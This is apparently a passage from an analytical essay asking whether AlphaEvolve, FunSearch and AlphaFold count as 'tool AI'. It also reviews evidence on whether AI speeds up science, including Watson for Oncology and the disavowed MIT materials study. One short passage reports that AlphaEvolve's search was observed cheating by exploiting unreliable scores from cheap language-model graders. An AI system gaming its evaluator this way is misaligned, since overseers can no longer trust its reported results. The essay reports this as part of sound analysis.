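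## Are FunSearch and AlphaEvolve narrow tools if they run on a general language model?

AlphaEvolve uses Gemini to generate candidate solutions, and Gemini can also draft a contract or explain a joke. FunSearch used a version of PaLM 2, an earlier general model from Google, with extra training on code. Both systems are therefore awkward evidence for the tool argument. If they count as tools, they show that one tool can make discoveries in many fields, but if they are general AI with a scoring program attached, their success is a reason to build better general models.

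### The case for calling them tools

A person decides what counts as success before the search begins. Novikov and colleagues write that a human defines the "What?" and AlphaEvolve works out the "How?". The language model does not choose which of its programs survive, because the evaluator scores them. Romera-Paredes and colleagues think FunSearch's model makes little use of information about the problem, and they see it as a source of varied programs "with occasionally interesting ideas".

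People can also check the results without trusting the model, though this is easier for some tasks than others. A computer can check a cap set completely. AlphaEvolve's formula for Google's data centres only ranks machines that the scheduling software has already found can run the job, so a bad formula would mainly waste capacity. AlphaEvolve's changes to a routine that language models use to process text were harder to check. During the search, the evaluator compared each new version with the original on random inputs. This could miss a rare error, so human experts had to examine the final code.

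This resembles the composite systems that Aguirre accepts in *Keep the Future Human*, provided no component is close to AGI. He traces the idea to earlier proposals such as Eric Drexler's "Comprehensive AI Services", in which many specialised services do the work that others expect from a single general agent.

AlphaEvolve has the human oversight Aguirre wants, and it can work only on problems with an automatic evaluator. But Gemini, the language model it runs on, can attempt almost anything. Whether AlphaEvolve meets Aguirre's condition therefore depends on how close its language model is to AGI, and DeepMind can swap in a stronger model without changing the rest of the system.

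### The case against

AlphaEvolve repeats a fixed cycle, so it is not an agent in the stricter sense of a system that chooses its own sequence of actions. DeepMind calls it a "coding agent", but companies use the word "agent" loosely, so the label is weak evidence of agency. Google DeepMind's May 2026 update was more accurate when it said AlphaEvolve was becoming a "versatile, general-purpose system". AlphaEvolve surpassed AlphaTensor at matrix multiplication, the one job AlphaTensor was built for, and the same software has worked on sphere arrangements, databases and power grids. In Aguirre's terms, it has high capability and considerable generality, and only its limited autonomy makes it a tool.

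The program around the model limits its autonomy, but anyone with access to the model can run it inside a different program. Aguirre concedes in a footnote that it may be hard to build an extremely general and capable system that people can't easily make autonomous. A company that develops a stronger Gemini for AlphaEvolve can also use it for everything else, including agents. AlphaFold doesn't create this problem, because no change of prompt or surrounding software would enable it to plan.

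AlphaEvolve also performs better with a stronger language model, according to Novikov and colleagues. If new discoveries require ever stronger general models, people who want to stop short of AGI will have to give up some of those discoveries. How many they would lose depends on what smaller or older models can do.

### How much depends on the strength of the model?

AlphaFold doesn't need a general model. Training it took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4, according to Aguirre. FunSearch needs a language model, but not an especially good one. Romera-Paredes and colleagues also tried StarCoder, an open model, and found that the choice of model made little difference as long as it was trained on enough code.

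How much AlphaEvolve relies on a capable general model depends on the problem. Georgiev and colleagues compared an expensive model with one that cost about 15 times less for input and 30 times less for output. They tested both on finding a curve of fixed width and area whose greatest overlap with its own sliding mirror image is as small as possible. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls but could still beat the published record for a few dollars. On the harder problem of finding small point sets in a plane, it never found the most elaborate constructions. Using only expensive models sometimes gave worse results than mixing in cheap ones, perhaps because the weaker models suggested different approaches.

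Other groups have since tried AlphaEvolve's problems with models that anyone can download. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) used a model with 8 billion weights, and *CodeEvolve* used both a 30-billion-weight model and Gemini 2.5. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with about 120 billion weights. That paper kept the weights fixed and gave the model a memory to update during the search.

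| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ThetaEvolve (8 billion) | CodeEvolve (30 billion) | CodeEvolve (Gemini 2.5) | gpt-oss-120b with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 circles in a square (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.63598 | 2.63597 | – |
| 11 hexagons in a larger hexagon (lower is better) | 3.930 | – | 4.028 | 3.938 | – |
| Curve with the smallest peak overlap (lower is better) | 1.5032 | 1.5031 | 1.5134 | 1.5544 | 1.5027 |
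| Curve with the most even overlap (higher is better) | 0.961 | 0.947 | 0.881 | 0.871 | 0.961 |

Model strength explains only part of this pattern. Gemini 2.5 did better than the 30-billion-parameter model on the hexagons but worse on both curves, so CodeEvolve's poor results on the curves probably came from its search method or its budget. On the circles, the small model passed AlphaEvolve's score after about 900 calls costing $6, while Gemini 2.5 needed about 400 calls costing $35.

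Good search design can also reduce the need for large models. *LEVI* (Tanveer, 2026) sends about 90 per cent of requests to a small model and asks a larger one only for occasional, completely different approaches. It got the best score on six of seven computer-systems problems, such as scheduling database transactions. It spent $4.50 to $12.50 on each of the seven, compared with $15 to $30 for other systems that used GPT-5 or Gemini 3.0 Pro. Tanveer compared his own system with other groups' published results, so the findings need independent confirmation.

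*Large Language Model-Driven Full-Component Evolution of Adaptive Large Neighborhood Search* (2026) used several language models to improve a standard method for problems such as route planning. Some models produced clearly better results than others, but all of them improved on the original method.

These results don't show that frontier models, the most advanced of their time, were unnecessary. Most of the groups chose problems on which earlier systems had already found better answers, and Georgiev and colleagues' experiment with hints shows how much it helps to know that a better answer exists. Small models also get some of their ability from large ones. ThetaEvolve's model, Distill-Qwen3-8B, was trained on the output of a larger model, a process called distillation, and would probably have been weaker without it.

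Freezing models at their present level would sacrifice less progress than never having built them. With its weights fixed and no memory, gpt-oss-120b reached 1.5060 on the smallest-peak problem. Retraining it during the search improved this to 1.5029, but adding a memory instead, with the weights still fixed, did slightly better at 1.5027. Researchers could keep making progress on such problems with a frozen model.

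Aguirre quotes the economist Michael Webb's opinion that models of GPT-4's generation could power 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth". The experiments support this slightly, but only for work that a computer can score. They also can't show which discoveries need a model that doesn't exist yet. The results of Gideoni and colleagues suggest that a newer model can make up for a simpler search, and a freeze would prevent that kind of progress.

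### A tool that speeds up general AI

AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. Novikov and colleagues describe this as a new case of Gemini optimising its own training. A system that qualifies as a tool therefore helped to build the kind of general model that a tool-only policy might eventually forbid.

The direct effect was small, and even an infinitely fast version of the routine that AlphaEvolve improved would save only about 5 per cent of the training time. Further gains would have to come from other parts of the process. If each one cut the remaining time by 1 per cent, it would take 69 of them to halve the total, since

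0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5.

Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate in 2025 and wrote that each round of improvement takes months.

The indirect effects could be larger. AlphaEvolve cut the work on the routine from months of engineering to days of automated experiments, which frees some of the people who build Gemini for other work. Google DeepMind now uses it regularly in designing AI chips, and reports that the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models with it. As a natural next step, Novikov and colleagues suggested distilling what AlphaEvolve achieves into the next Gemini, so that the model could do more on its own and then make AlphaEvolve stronger.

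People could therefore have full control of AlphaEvolve and still use it to build AGI. The same is true of compilers and chip-design software, which nobody proposes to ban. Because a policy against AGI could not realistically ban every useful tool, it would have to restrict what developers build, for example by limiting computing power. Aguirre's proposal already combines tools with enforced limits. The need for limits is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes that good tools alone will draw developers away from AGI, since the same tools make AGI cheaper to pursue. However, Google DeepMind also lists safety measures for frontier models among AlphaEvolve's uses.

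### Three tests

AlphaFold and AlphaEvolve have very different components, but they can be compared by what people let them decide and do.

| System | Who chooses the problem? | Who judges the result? | What can it act on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | The user | The user, helped by confidence scores and experiments | Nothing; it returns a structure |
| FunSearch | The user | An evaluator written by the user | One function, run within time and memory limits |
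| AlphaEvolve | The user | An evaluator supplied by the user, sometimes with grades from a language model | Whole programs, which may run for hours on many chips |
| Autonomous research agent | The agent, within a broad goal | Mostly the agent, until people review its work | Whatever its operators connect it to, such as the web or laboratory equipment |

DeepMind's Aletheia comes close to the type of system described in the last row. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) reports that it produced several mathematics papers with minimal human intervention. But an agent could write a paper almost alone on a problem that a person chose.

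AlphaFold, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve are most clearly tools in that they work on the problem the user gives them. AlphaEvolve can have its language model rewrite parts of its own prompts, and Georgiev and colleagues would like it to choose its own search settings, which they call a step towards greater autonomy. Neither ability would let it choose a different problem.

FunSearch is clearly a tool in how it judges results, but AlphaEvolve's status depends on how people set it up. Some goals, such as making a program simple, are hard to express as a formula, so AlphaEvolve lets users have a language model grade how well programs meet them. The user then has to trust a model's judgement again. The cheating that Georgiev and colleagues observed included exploiting unreliable answers from cheap language models.

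Deployment has the most influence on what the system can act on. CodeEvolve runs each candidate program in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limits on time and memory. Google's engineers tested AlphaEvolve's scheduling formula on recent data before they put it into use. If they instead let AlphaEvolve install its best programs in live data centres without review, it would be much closer to an agent, even with the same model and search.

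A newer design gives the language model more freedom within the search. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) uses persistent agents where AlphaEvolve-style systems send single requests to a model. The agents design and run their own experiments, with up to ten analyses for each program they submit. People still supply the task and the evaluator, so this design passes the first two tests as easily as AlphaEvolve. But the model now decides what to investigate between submissions, and the safety of this depends on what the experiments can access.

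## Which scientific problems suit narrow systems?

The six systems work in very different ways and are alike mostly in the problems DeepMind gave them. In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, Hassabis (2024) listed three features that make a problem suitable for AI. The problem should have a vast number of possible answers and a clear objective, meaning a measure that a computer can use to tell a better answer from a worse one. There should also be plenty of data, an accurate and efficient simulator, or both.

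His two main examples were Go, which has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, and proteins, where a typical chain has about 10³⁰⁰ possible shapes by one estimate. No computer could try them all, but a program can learn from data or simulation which possibilities are promising and use that to guide a search.

This description fits GNoME, AlphaDev, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve best, because they search through possible crystals or programs. GraphCast computes one forecast from the current weather without searching, so it depends on the objective and the data. AlphaDev needed no archive, because running a program shows exactly what it does.

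| System | Source of data | Objective | Cost of checking an answer | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Experimental structures and sequence databases | Match the experimental structure | Months to years of laboratory work for a new protein | The archive, the blind test and the choice of protein |
| GNoME | Computed energies of known crystals | A lower energy than competing compounds | A DFT calculation for the energy; days to months in a laboratory for the crystal | The databases, the rules for swapping elements and all the laboratory work |
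| GraphCast | ERA5, four decades of reconstructed weather | The smallest average squared error | A wait of up to ten days | The archive and the starting state for each forecast |
| AlphaDev | Its own games | Correct output in the shortest time | About a microsecond for a three-number sort | The routine, the permitted instructions and the tests |
| FunSearch | The text and code that trained its language model | The evaluator's score, such as the size of a cap set | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | The evaluator, the skeleton and the symmetry they noticed |
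| AlphaEvolve | The text and code that trained its language models | One or more scores from an evaluator | Up to several hours on many chips | The evaluator, a starting program and expert hints |

### What it costs to check an answer

A program that learns by trial has to check many candidate solutions, so the cost of each check limits which problems it can be used on. FunSearch generated about a million programs to get its results. If checking each one had cost $100,000, as determining a protein structure by experiment can, the search would have cost about $100 billion.

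A processor can test a three-number sorting routine on every possible order in about a microsecond. A ten-day forecast takes ten days to check, but checking it takes almost no extra work because weather services measure the weather anyway. Claims about new crystals take longer to verify, and the A-Lab's creators were still correcting their 2023 list of successes in 2026.

Drugs take the longest to check. Biohub (2026), a non-profit research institute backed by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, reports that its protein model ESMFold2 needed only days of computing to design proteins that bind to five disease targets. But it says that developing a single candidate of this kind typically takes three to four years, before any testing in patients. GenBio AI, a company that hopes to shorten the process by simulating cells, says the whole process takes more than ten years and costs $2 billion for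 each successful drug. Isomorphic Labs has 17 candidate molecules under development, according to The Economist's *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers*, and most of that checking still has to be done.

Drug design has the vast number of possibilities that Hassabis looks for. He told the Academy of Achievement that the number of possible compounds is astronomical and that chemists would have to test each one laboriously. But drug design lacks a quick way to score the result people want, which is a patient's recovery. Researchers first score something else, such as how tightly a molecule binds to its target, and a molecule that scores well can still be poisonous.

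GNoME had the same trouble even though it met all three of Hassabis's criteria, because its objective was low computed energy, while chemists wanted new compounds they could make and use. The criteria help predict whether a program will do well on its objective, but someone still has to judge whether the objective is the right one.

Claims about the six systems held up best when outsiders could check them against something the system had not produced. Anyone with a computer can confirm FunSearch's cap set or AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying matrices. CASP's assessors compared AlphaFold's predictions with unpublished structures, and the National Hurricane Center scored DeepMind's cyclone forecasts against real storms. GNoME's list, however, rested on DFT, which had also produced its training data, and the claim to have discovered millions of materials shrank when chemists examined the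 entries.

An independent check on a system's results seems to matter more than an easy one. Determining a new protein structure is expensive, but experimenters were already paying for the structures in CASP for their own reasons. AlphaDev's results were the easiest to check, but the check showed only whether its routines sorted correctly. Judging whether they were a major advance required comparing them with other methods, and outsiders did most of that comparison after the announcement.

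Six systems from one company can't establish a general rule. The pattern is also partly a selection effect, because nobody can confirm a claim that is too expensive to test. Some of GNoME's untested crystals may still turn out to be real and useful.

### The data behind the breakthroughs

AlphaFold was trained on protein structures that scientists had been collecting since the mid-1950s, as *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* recounts. The Protein Data Bank opened in 1971, and the US government has supported it without interruption since, according to *Updated resources for exploring experimentally-determined PDB structures and Computed Structure Models*.

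RCSB PDB, the archive's US data centre, estimates that replicating its contents would cost more than $23 billion. A slightly older version of the estimate, in RCSB PDB's *Impact*, multiplies more than 200,000 structures by an assumed average cost of $100,000 each to get more than $20 billion. An economic analysis in 2017 put the figure at $12 billion, and the estimate has probably risen mainly because the archive has grown.

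The average cost is the weakest part of the calculation. Pacific Standard's *Protein Data Bank Deposits Are Life’s Building Blocks*, an older magazine article, gives $50,000 to $250,000 for an average structure and $1 million to $2 million for a difficult one. At the rate for an average structure, 230,000 structures would cost between $11.5 billion and $57.5 billion.

These figures are all estimates of the cost of repeating the work, which may differ from what funders spent. AlphaFold also needed less than the whole archive, because its training data stopped in April 2018 and many entries show the same protein more than once. Even so, the measurements must have cost billions of dollars, and DeepMind could download them for free.

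*Protein Data Bank (PDB)* puts the cost of preserving the archive's data at about 1 per cent of the cost of determining the structures. That money pays for experts to review every deposit and put it into a standard form, which is much of what made the archive useful to AlphaFold.

GraphCast also depended on an archive, the decades of weather measurements behind ERA5. Few sciences have comparable archives, so a company that wants to repeat AlphaFold's success in another field may first have to wait for decades of measurements, or pay for them. More general AI wouldn't remove the need for new measurements, so the shortage of data is not in itself a reason to build AGI.

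Several funders are now trying to create comparable data sets. The largest effort is Biohub's Virtual Biology Initiative, which aims to train models that predict how cells respond to interventions such as drugs. When it launched the project in April, Biohub (2026) said an accurate model of the cell would need orders of magnitude more data than exists. In October, Biohub's *Open data for predictive AI models of biology* (2026) announced commitments totaling $1.8 billion. Biohub is providing $500 million, the US Department of Energy more than $500 million over five years, and Google DeepMind, Isomorphic Labs and Meta a combined $300 million. The rest is the value of data sets the government had already funded through the National Institutes of Health, so about $1.3 billion is new money.

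*Meta, Google DeepMind and the US back Biohub's $1.8bn AI biology push* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies will get the data a year before everyone else. The Protein Data Bank, by contrast, is free to all. The objective is also less obvious than AlphaFold's. A protein structure can be written as a list of coordinates, but a cell can respond to a drug by changing the activity of thousands of genes, altering its shape or dying, and researchers will have to decide which of these a model should predict accurately.

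Other programmes are smaller. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is offering grants to make existing data sets usable by AI. NJIT's *Unlocking Dataset Value for AI-Enabled Scientific Discovery (AI Datasets)* lists the funding at $60 million to $100 million. Renaissance Philanthropy, which is also helping Biohub raise money, has invited proposals for new scientific data sets and cites the Protein Data Bank as a model.

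### Watson for Oncology

In his lecture, Hassabis mentioned other DeepMind projects, such as detecting eye disease and controlling the plasma in a fusion reactor, but like the six systems, they are known because they worked. A problem that met the criteria would be a good bet if companies had begun ten such projects to get six successes, but not if they had begun 600. Nobody publishes the count, so failures that journalists have investigated are especially informative.

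IBM built its Watson system to answer general-knowledge questions, and in 2011 it beat the best human players of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* IBM then tried to adapt it to medicine. Its cancer product, Watson for Oncology, recommended treatments based on a patient's details. Shadbolt (2022), in *From So Simple a Beginning*, uses the attempt to show how hard it is to transfer a skill from one task to another.

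The health news site STAT investigated IBM's Watson cancer system in 2017, and Scientific American republished the report as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. STAT found that about two dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York hospital, had taught the system which treatments they preferred. The training did not account for whether patients lived or died. It had taken nearly six years to train the system on seven types of cancer, and treatment guidelines could change within a week.

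In effect, Watson's objective was to agree with these doctors. Most of the public research on it also measured how often its advice matched that of other cancer specialists. The rate was as high as 96 per cent for some cancers in some countries, and about 33 per cent in an unpublished Danish study, after which the hospital decided not to buy Watson. Even perfect agreement would only have shown that Watson could repeat existing practice, and in some cases there was no established practice. STAT's reporters watched three specialists try to decide what Watson should recommend for bladder cancer that had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy, with little evidence for any option.

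A year later, STAT obtained internal IBM presentations, which Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018) summarises. According to the presentations, the system's errors came partly from training on a small number of invented cases. In one example, Watson recommended a drug for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, although the drug carried a warning against use in patients with serious bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed such errors had occurred in testing, not in advice for real patients, and *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* (Morris, 2018) reports that no patients were harmed. The hospital also defended the invented cases, saying that old patient records don't reflect the newest treatments. That is a fair point, but invented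 patients have no outcomes from which a system can learn what works.

The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston tried to build its own adviser with Watson, and gave up after more than three years and $60 million. STAT reported internal allegations of overspending and mismanagement. Lynda Chin, who led the project, said the medical records were full of abbreviations and errors, and that even 10,000 lung cancer patients were too few to show which groups respond to which treatment. Doctors often don't have the missing information either. MIT Technology Review's *A Reality Check for IBM’s AI Ambitions* describes a surgeon who could not say when patients usually got back to their normal routines after a knee replacement.

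Watson for Oncology was a poor candidate by Hassabis's criteria. It had no measure of success beyond doctors' opinions, little suitable data and no simulator of a patient, so its failure supports the criteria more than it discredits narrow AI. But the criteria are easier to apply in hindsight. The head of IBM's health division told STAT that "the sheer amount of data", referring to patient cases and millions of articles, removed any bias, though IBM later said she had meant Watson in general. A company choosing a project should ask whether its data record the result people care about. A doctor's preference is only a guess at what will help the patient, whereas the Protein Data Bank records the protein structures that AlphaFold predicts.

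### Work without a score

Some scientific work has no ready objective, however much data there is. One example is choosing what to study, since the value of a question may not become clear for decades. In the research on fertilisation, biologists chose the question and AlphaFold helped to answer it. Another example is designing a new kind of measurement, because there are no past results from an instrument that doesn't exist yet.

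Forming theories is hard to score even with plenty of evidence. Einstein's special theory of relativity, published in 1905, made the same predictions as Hendrik Lorentz's existing theory for the experiments of the day. A program that scored theories only by their fit to the data would have rated the two equal. Physicists came to prefer Einstein's because it explained the results from simpler principles and led to further ideas.

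Hassabis recognises this limit. He told Kantrowitz in January 2025 that AI could play Go at world-champion level but was still far from inventing a game like it (*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, 2025). He told Big Technology that finding a new theory of physics would go well beyond solving a set problem, even one like AlphaFold's. He has since proposed the "Einstein test", which asks whether a system with only the evidence available to Einstein could rediscover relativity. Semafor thought the models of mid-2026 would probably fail it.

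Manyika and Hassabis (2026) are more optimistic in *AI is transforming science*. They report that AI co-scientist, another Google system, independently proposed hypotheses that researchers had spent years developing, including one about how bacteria become resistant to antibiotics. This suggests that AI can help form theories. But people had already judged the question worth asking, and they could recognise a good answer because they had reached it themselves.

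Supporters of tool AI can reply that people can keep doing this work. Hassabis made a similar point on the day he won the prize, saying in Nobel Prize's *Demis Hassabis* (2024) that the best scientists "paired with these kinds of tools" would do incredible things. All six systems depended on such a partnership. People can also apply narrow systems to more problems by devising scores for those that lack them, as CASP's organisers did for protein structure in 1994. Such a score usually omits part of the problem, as CASP's omitted how a chain folds.

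Hassabis doesn't expect this division of labour to last. According to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, by October 2026 he expected AGI, which he defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years. If he is right, machines will soon be able to choose the questions too, and scientists who keep choosing them will do so by preference.

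## Has AI made science as a whole faster?

AI can solve particular problems without speeding up science as a whole. People who say it has sped up science may mean that there are more papers, more citations, more discoveries or more benefits to people outside science. Any of these can rise without the others. A researcher can split one result into three papers, and hundreds of people can cite a paper that turns out to be wrong. A discovery, such as how sperm recognise eggs, may take decades to help a patient, if it ever does. Most of the evidence is about papers and citations because they are the easiest to count.

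### Scientists who use AI publish more

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It left out computer science and mathematics, where many papers develop AI instead of using it.

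They trained a language model called BERT to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers used AI. Its first examples came from eight AI journals and conferences. The team then used the model to find more AI journals, and trained it again on papers from those. Experts labelled a sample of 1,320 papers by hand, and BERT's labels mostly matched theirs. It flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75 per cent of the total. This method misses any use of AI that a paper's title and abstract don't mention, such as when a biologist only looked up a structure in AlphaFold's database.

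Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI led their first project after an average of 7.3 years, compared with 8.7 for those who didn't. Teams on AI papers were smaller, mostly because they had fewer junior members.

These gaps probably exaggerate what AI did for the scientists. In their data on careers, Hao and colleagues counted anyone with at least one AI paper as a user, and people who publish more have more chances to qualify. Suppose every paper had a 0.75 per cent chance of using AI, whoever wrote it. A scientist with 40 papers would have a 26 per cent chance of counting as a user, and one with four papers would have a 3 per cent chance, even if AI had helped neither. The gaps persisted when the team compared scientists with similar early careers, but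 the team acknowledges that it can't fully establish cause. The Innovation Growth Lab followed researchers before and after they adopted AlphaFold, and found that papers per researcher rose by only 2.5 per cent.

### Has AI narrowed research?

Hao and colleagues also tested whether AI papers cover a narrower range of topics. They used another language model to map papers so that those on similar subjects were close together, then measured how widely samples of papers spread out. AI papers were spread 4.63 per cent less widely than the others. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22 per cent less likely to cite each other than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, which suggests that many researchers were working on the same popular problem without building on one another's work. The team's best explanation was that scientists use AI where data are plentiful.

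The study compares AI papers with other papers, so it doesn't show that science as a whole has narrowed. Because under 1 per cent of the papers used AI, the overall effect would have to be small so far. AI papers may also look more alike than they are because their abstracts share technical terms such as "neural network". In biology, AlphaFold seems to have had the opposite effect, drawing researchers towards the neglected proteins that Hill and Stein studied.

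*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) gives a more favourable account, based on over a million papers. It counts a paper as creative if it is both novel and useful to other scientists, with usefulness measured by citations. AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely than others to rank in the top tenth by this standard. Papers that applied existing AI tools did best at combining known ideas in unusual ways, while those that adapted AI to their own field introduced more new terms. This is also an association, and it doesn't contradict the narrowing of topics, because each paper can combine ideas in an unusual way even if the papers as a group cluster around the same subjects.

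### Do language models increase output?

Since 2023, many scientists have used chatbots to help write their papers. Kusumegi and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, used software to detect AI-written text in abstracts, and dated each author's adoption of chatbots to the month of their first flagged paper. On three websites where scientists share papers before peer review, authors who had adopted chatbots went on to post 36, 53 and 60 per cent more papers than similar authors who had not.

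Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, showed that this way of dating adoption can by itself produce an apparent increase in output. Authors can only be flagged in a month when they post a paper, so they are more likely to be flagged during productive periods. Renault and colleagues simulated authors whose output had nothing to do with AI and still saw it rise after "adoption". Real authors' output also rose when the researchers flagged papers at random or used data from before ChatGPT existed.

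The original team replied in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026). They accept that the problem can arise, but report that the increase persists under several other methods, which find no such increase in data from before ChatGPT. They also found the increase to be substantially larger than the one random flags produce. A later review, *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), concludes that the size of the causal effect is still unknown.

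An experiment can avoid this problem by deciding at random who gets the AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment on 31,020 papers that scientists had posted online in early 2024. For about half the papers, the researchers emailed the scientists a link to comments written by a language model. Over the next month, those scientists posted 12.55 per cent more revised versions than the rest. Because scientists rarely revise a paper in any given month, this amounted to about one extra revision for every 200 papers. Some may also have revised only because the email reminded them of the paper. The experiment gives good evidence that the emails had a small effect on revisions, but it didn't measure discoveries. It also tested a general-purpose model used as a reviewer, which is very different from a tool like AlphaFold.

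### Could more papers slow progress?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think AI could even slow science down. In *Could AI slow science?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), they point out that the number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress seems to have stayed level or slowed. In one survey, scientists compared Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s and rated the later ones about as important as the earlier ones, although far more people were doing research by the 1980s.

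One proposed explanation for slow progress is that scientists have limited time to read. When thousands of new papers appear, they rely on the ones that are already famous and easily miss unusual ideas. Universities also reward researchers for publishing often, which favours safe projects. If this is what slows progress, AI that makes papers easier to write will make the problem worse. According to *AI in scientific publishing* (2026), an article in Science, careful human checks of AI-generated papers are also making publishing slower and more expensive.

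Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about errors. They have collected more than 600 papers in 30 fields with mistakes caused by machine learning. Most of that machine learning was older and narrower than today's chatbots. They also cite a review of over 400 papers on diagnosing COVID-19 with AI, none of which had produced a tool that doctors could use. An assessment of tool AI should count these failures as well as DeepMind's six successes.

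Narayanan and Kapoor's last concern is that accurate AI models could hold back scientists' understanding by keeping them attached to bad theories. Similarly, astronomers who believed that the planets circled the Earth could predict the planets' positions accurately by adding more and more small corrections to their theory. Better predictions would not have shown them that the theory was wrong.

The essay drew some support from people who use AI in research. A columnist who advises scientists on AI writing tools wrote in The Transmitter's *From bench to bot* that the essay expressed doubts he had never quite put into words. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter on *How AI could slow scientific progress* called its introduction and framing misleading. The essay opens with predictions about future AI, but most of its evidence is about AI that scientists already use, so it is stronger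 as a warning about present practice than as a forecast.

The measures of progress that Narayanan and Kapoor use are also weak, as they admit. One of them counts a paper as disruptive if later papers cite it without also citing its sources, and AlphaFold was not disruptive by that measure. They also accept that AI could help by finding errors in papers and checking whether results can be reproduced. Their argument is a good reason not to treat a rise in the number of papers as progress, but it doesn't show that AI has slowed science so far.

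### The study that MIT disavowed

A paper released in November 2024 seemed to provide much better evidence. In it, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described what happened when a US company gave its more than 1,000 researchers an AI tool for finding new materials. He reported that teams with the tool found 44 per cent more materials, filed 39 per cent more patents and produced 17 per cent more product innovations, according to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*. The paper appeared to trace the effect of AI from the laboratory to new products, which studies of publications can't do.

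Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two leading economists at MIT, praised the work. Then a computer scientist from outside the university raised concerns, according to Digital Watch's *Integrity concerns prompt MIT to reject AI innovation study*, and the two economists took their own doubts to the university. MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. Toner-Rodgers had left MIT by then. The university kept its review's findings confidential, citing student privacy laws, so it has not explained what was wrong with the data.

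No journal had published the paper, but researchers were already discussing it widely. Acemoglu and Autor said they were speaking out because the paper was influencing projections of what AI would do for science. Any forecast that used the 44 per cent figure needs a new basis. The affair removed what had looked like the best evidence that AI helps materials laboratories, though it doesn't show that AI fails to help them. It is also a reason to be cautious about other results that depend on a company's private data, including Google's figures for AlphaEvolve, although nothing suggests that those are false.

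### Why a tenfold speed-up can save less than half the time

Even if AI makes some research much faster, the slowest remaining steps limit the overall gain. Suppose, with round numbers for illustration, that a drug takes 12 years to develop. Early research takes five of them, and trials and approval take the other seven. If AI makes the early research ten times faster, the total becomes

5/10 + 7 = 7.5 years.

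The whole process is then 12/7.5 = 1.6 times as fast. In general, if a fraction *f* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Here *f* is 5/12. If AI did the early research instantly, the total would still be seven years, a speed-up of only about 1.7. That is six months less than if AI made the early research ten times faster.

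This calculation assumes that the drug works, but most drugs fail in trials. Suppose that one new drug for a disease enters trials each year and one in ten succeeds. On average, the first success will be the tenth drug, which enters trials nine years after the first one. If AI helps researchers choose better drugs, so that one in five succeeds, the average wait falls to four years. The first working treatment then arrives five years sooner, slightly more than the four and a half years saved by making early research ten times faster.

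Testing more drugs would also shorten the wait, if there were enough money and patients for the extra trials. If the number of trials stayed the same, faster early research would mostly produce a longer queue of drugs waiting to be tested. But better drugs still take as long to test, a point that Transformer's August 2026 article *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* reports from Ruxandra Teslo, who writes about drug development. Researchers have to wait five years, for example, to find out whether a treatment keeps patients free of cancer for that long.

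Researchers can get round this by measuring something that changes sooner, such as a substance in the blood that predicts survival. AI could help find such measures, but researchers would need data from ordinary, slow trials to confirm that they work.

### Is intelligence what cancer research lacks?

Companies building superintelligence often say that it will cure cancer. *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer* (Center for Humane Technology, 2026) explains that this promise is also used against anyone who wants to slow down because, if it is true, delay would mean more deaths. In March 2026, the physician Emilia Javorsky challenged the promise in *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer*. She works for the Future of Life Institute, Tegmark's organisation, so her essay is part of the same campaign for building tool AI instead of superintelligence.

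Javorsky argues that data, time and incentives hold cancer research back more than a lack of intelligence does. Medicine lacks both the complete rules and the plentiful good data that suit AI. Hospitals designed their electronic records mainly for billing, and many published results in biology can't be repeated. The length of a trial also depends on how quickly the disease progresses. Supporters of faster medicine often cite the COVID-19 vaccines, which took about nine months, but she replies that COVID-19 runs its course in two weeks while chronic diseases take decades.

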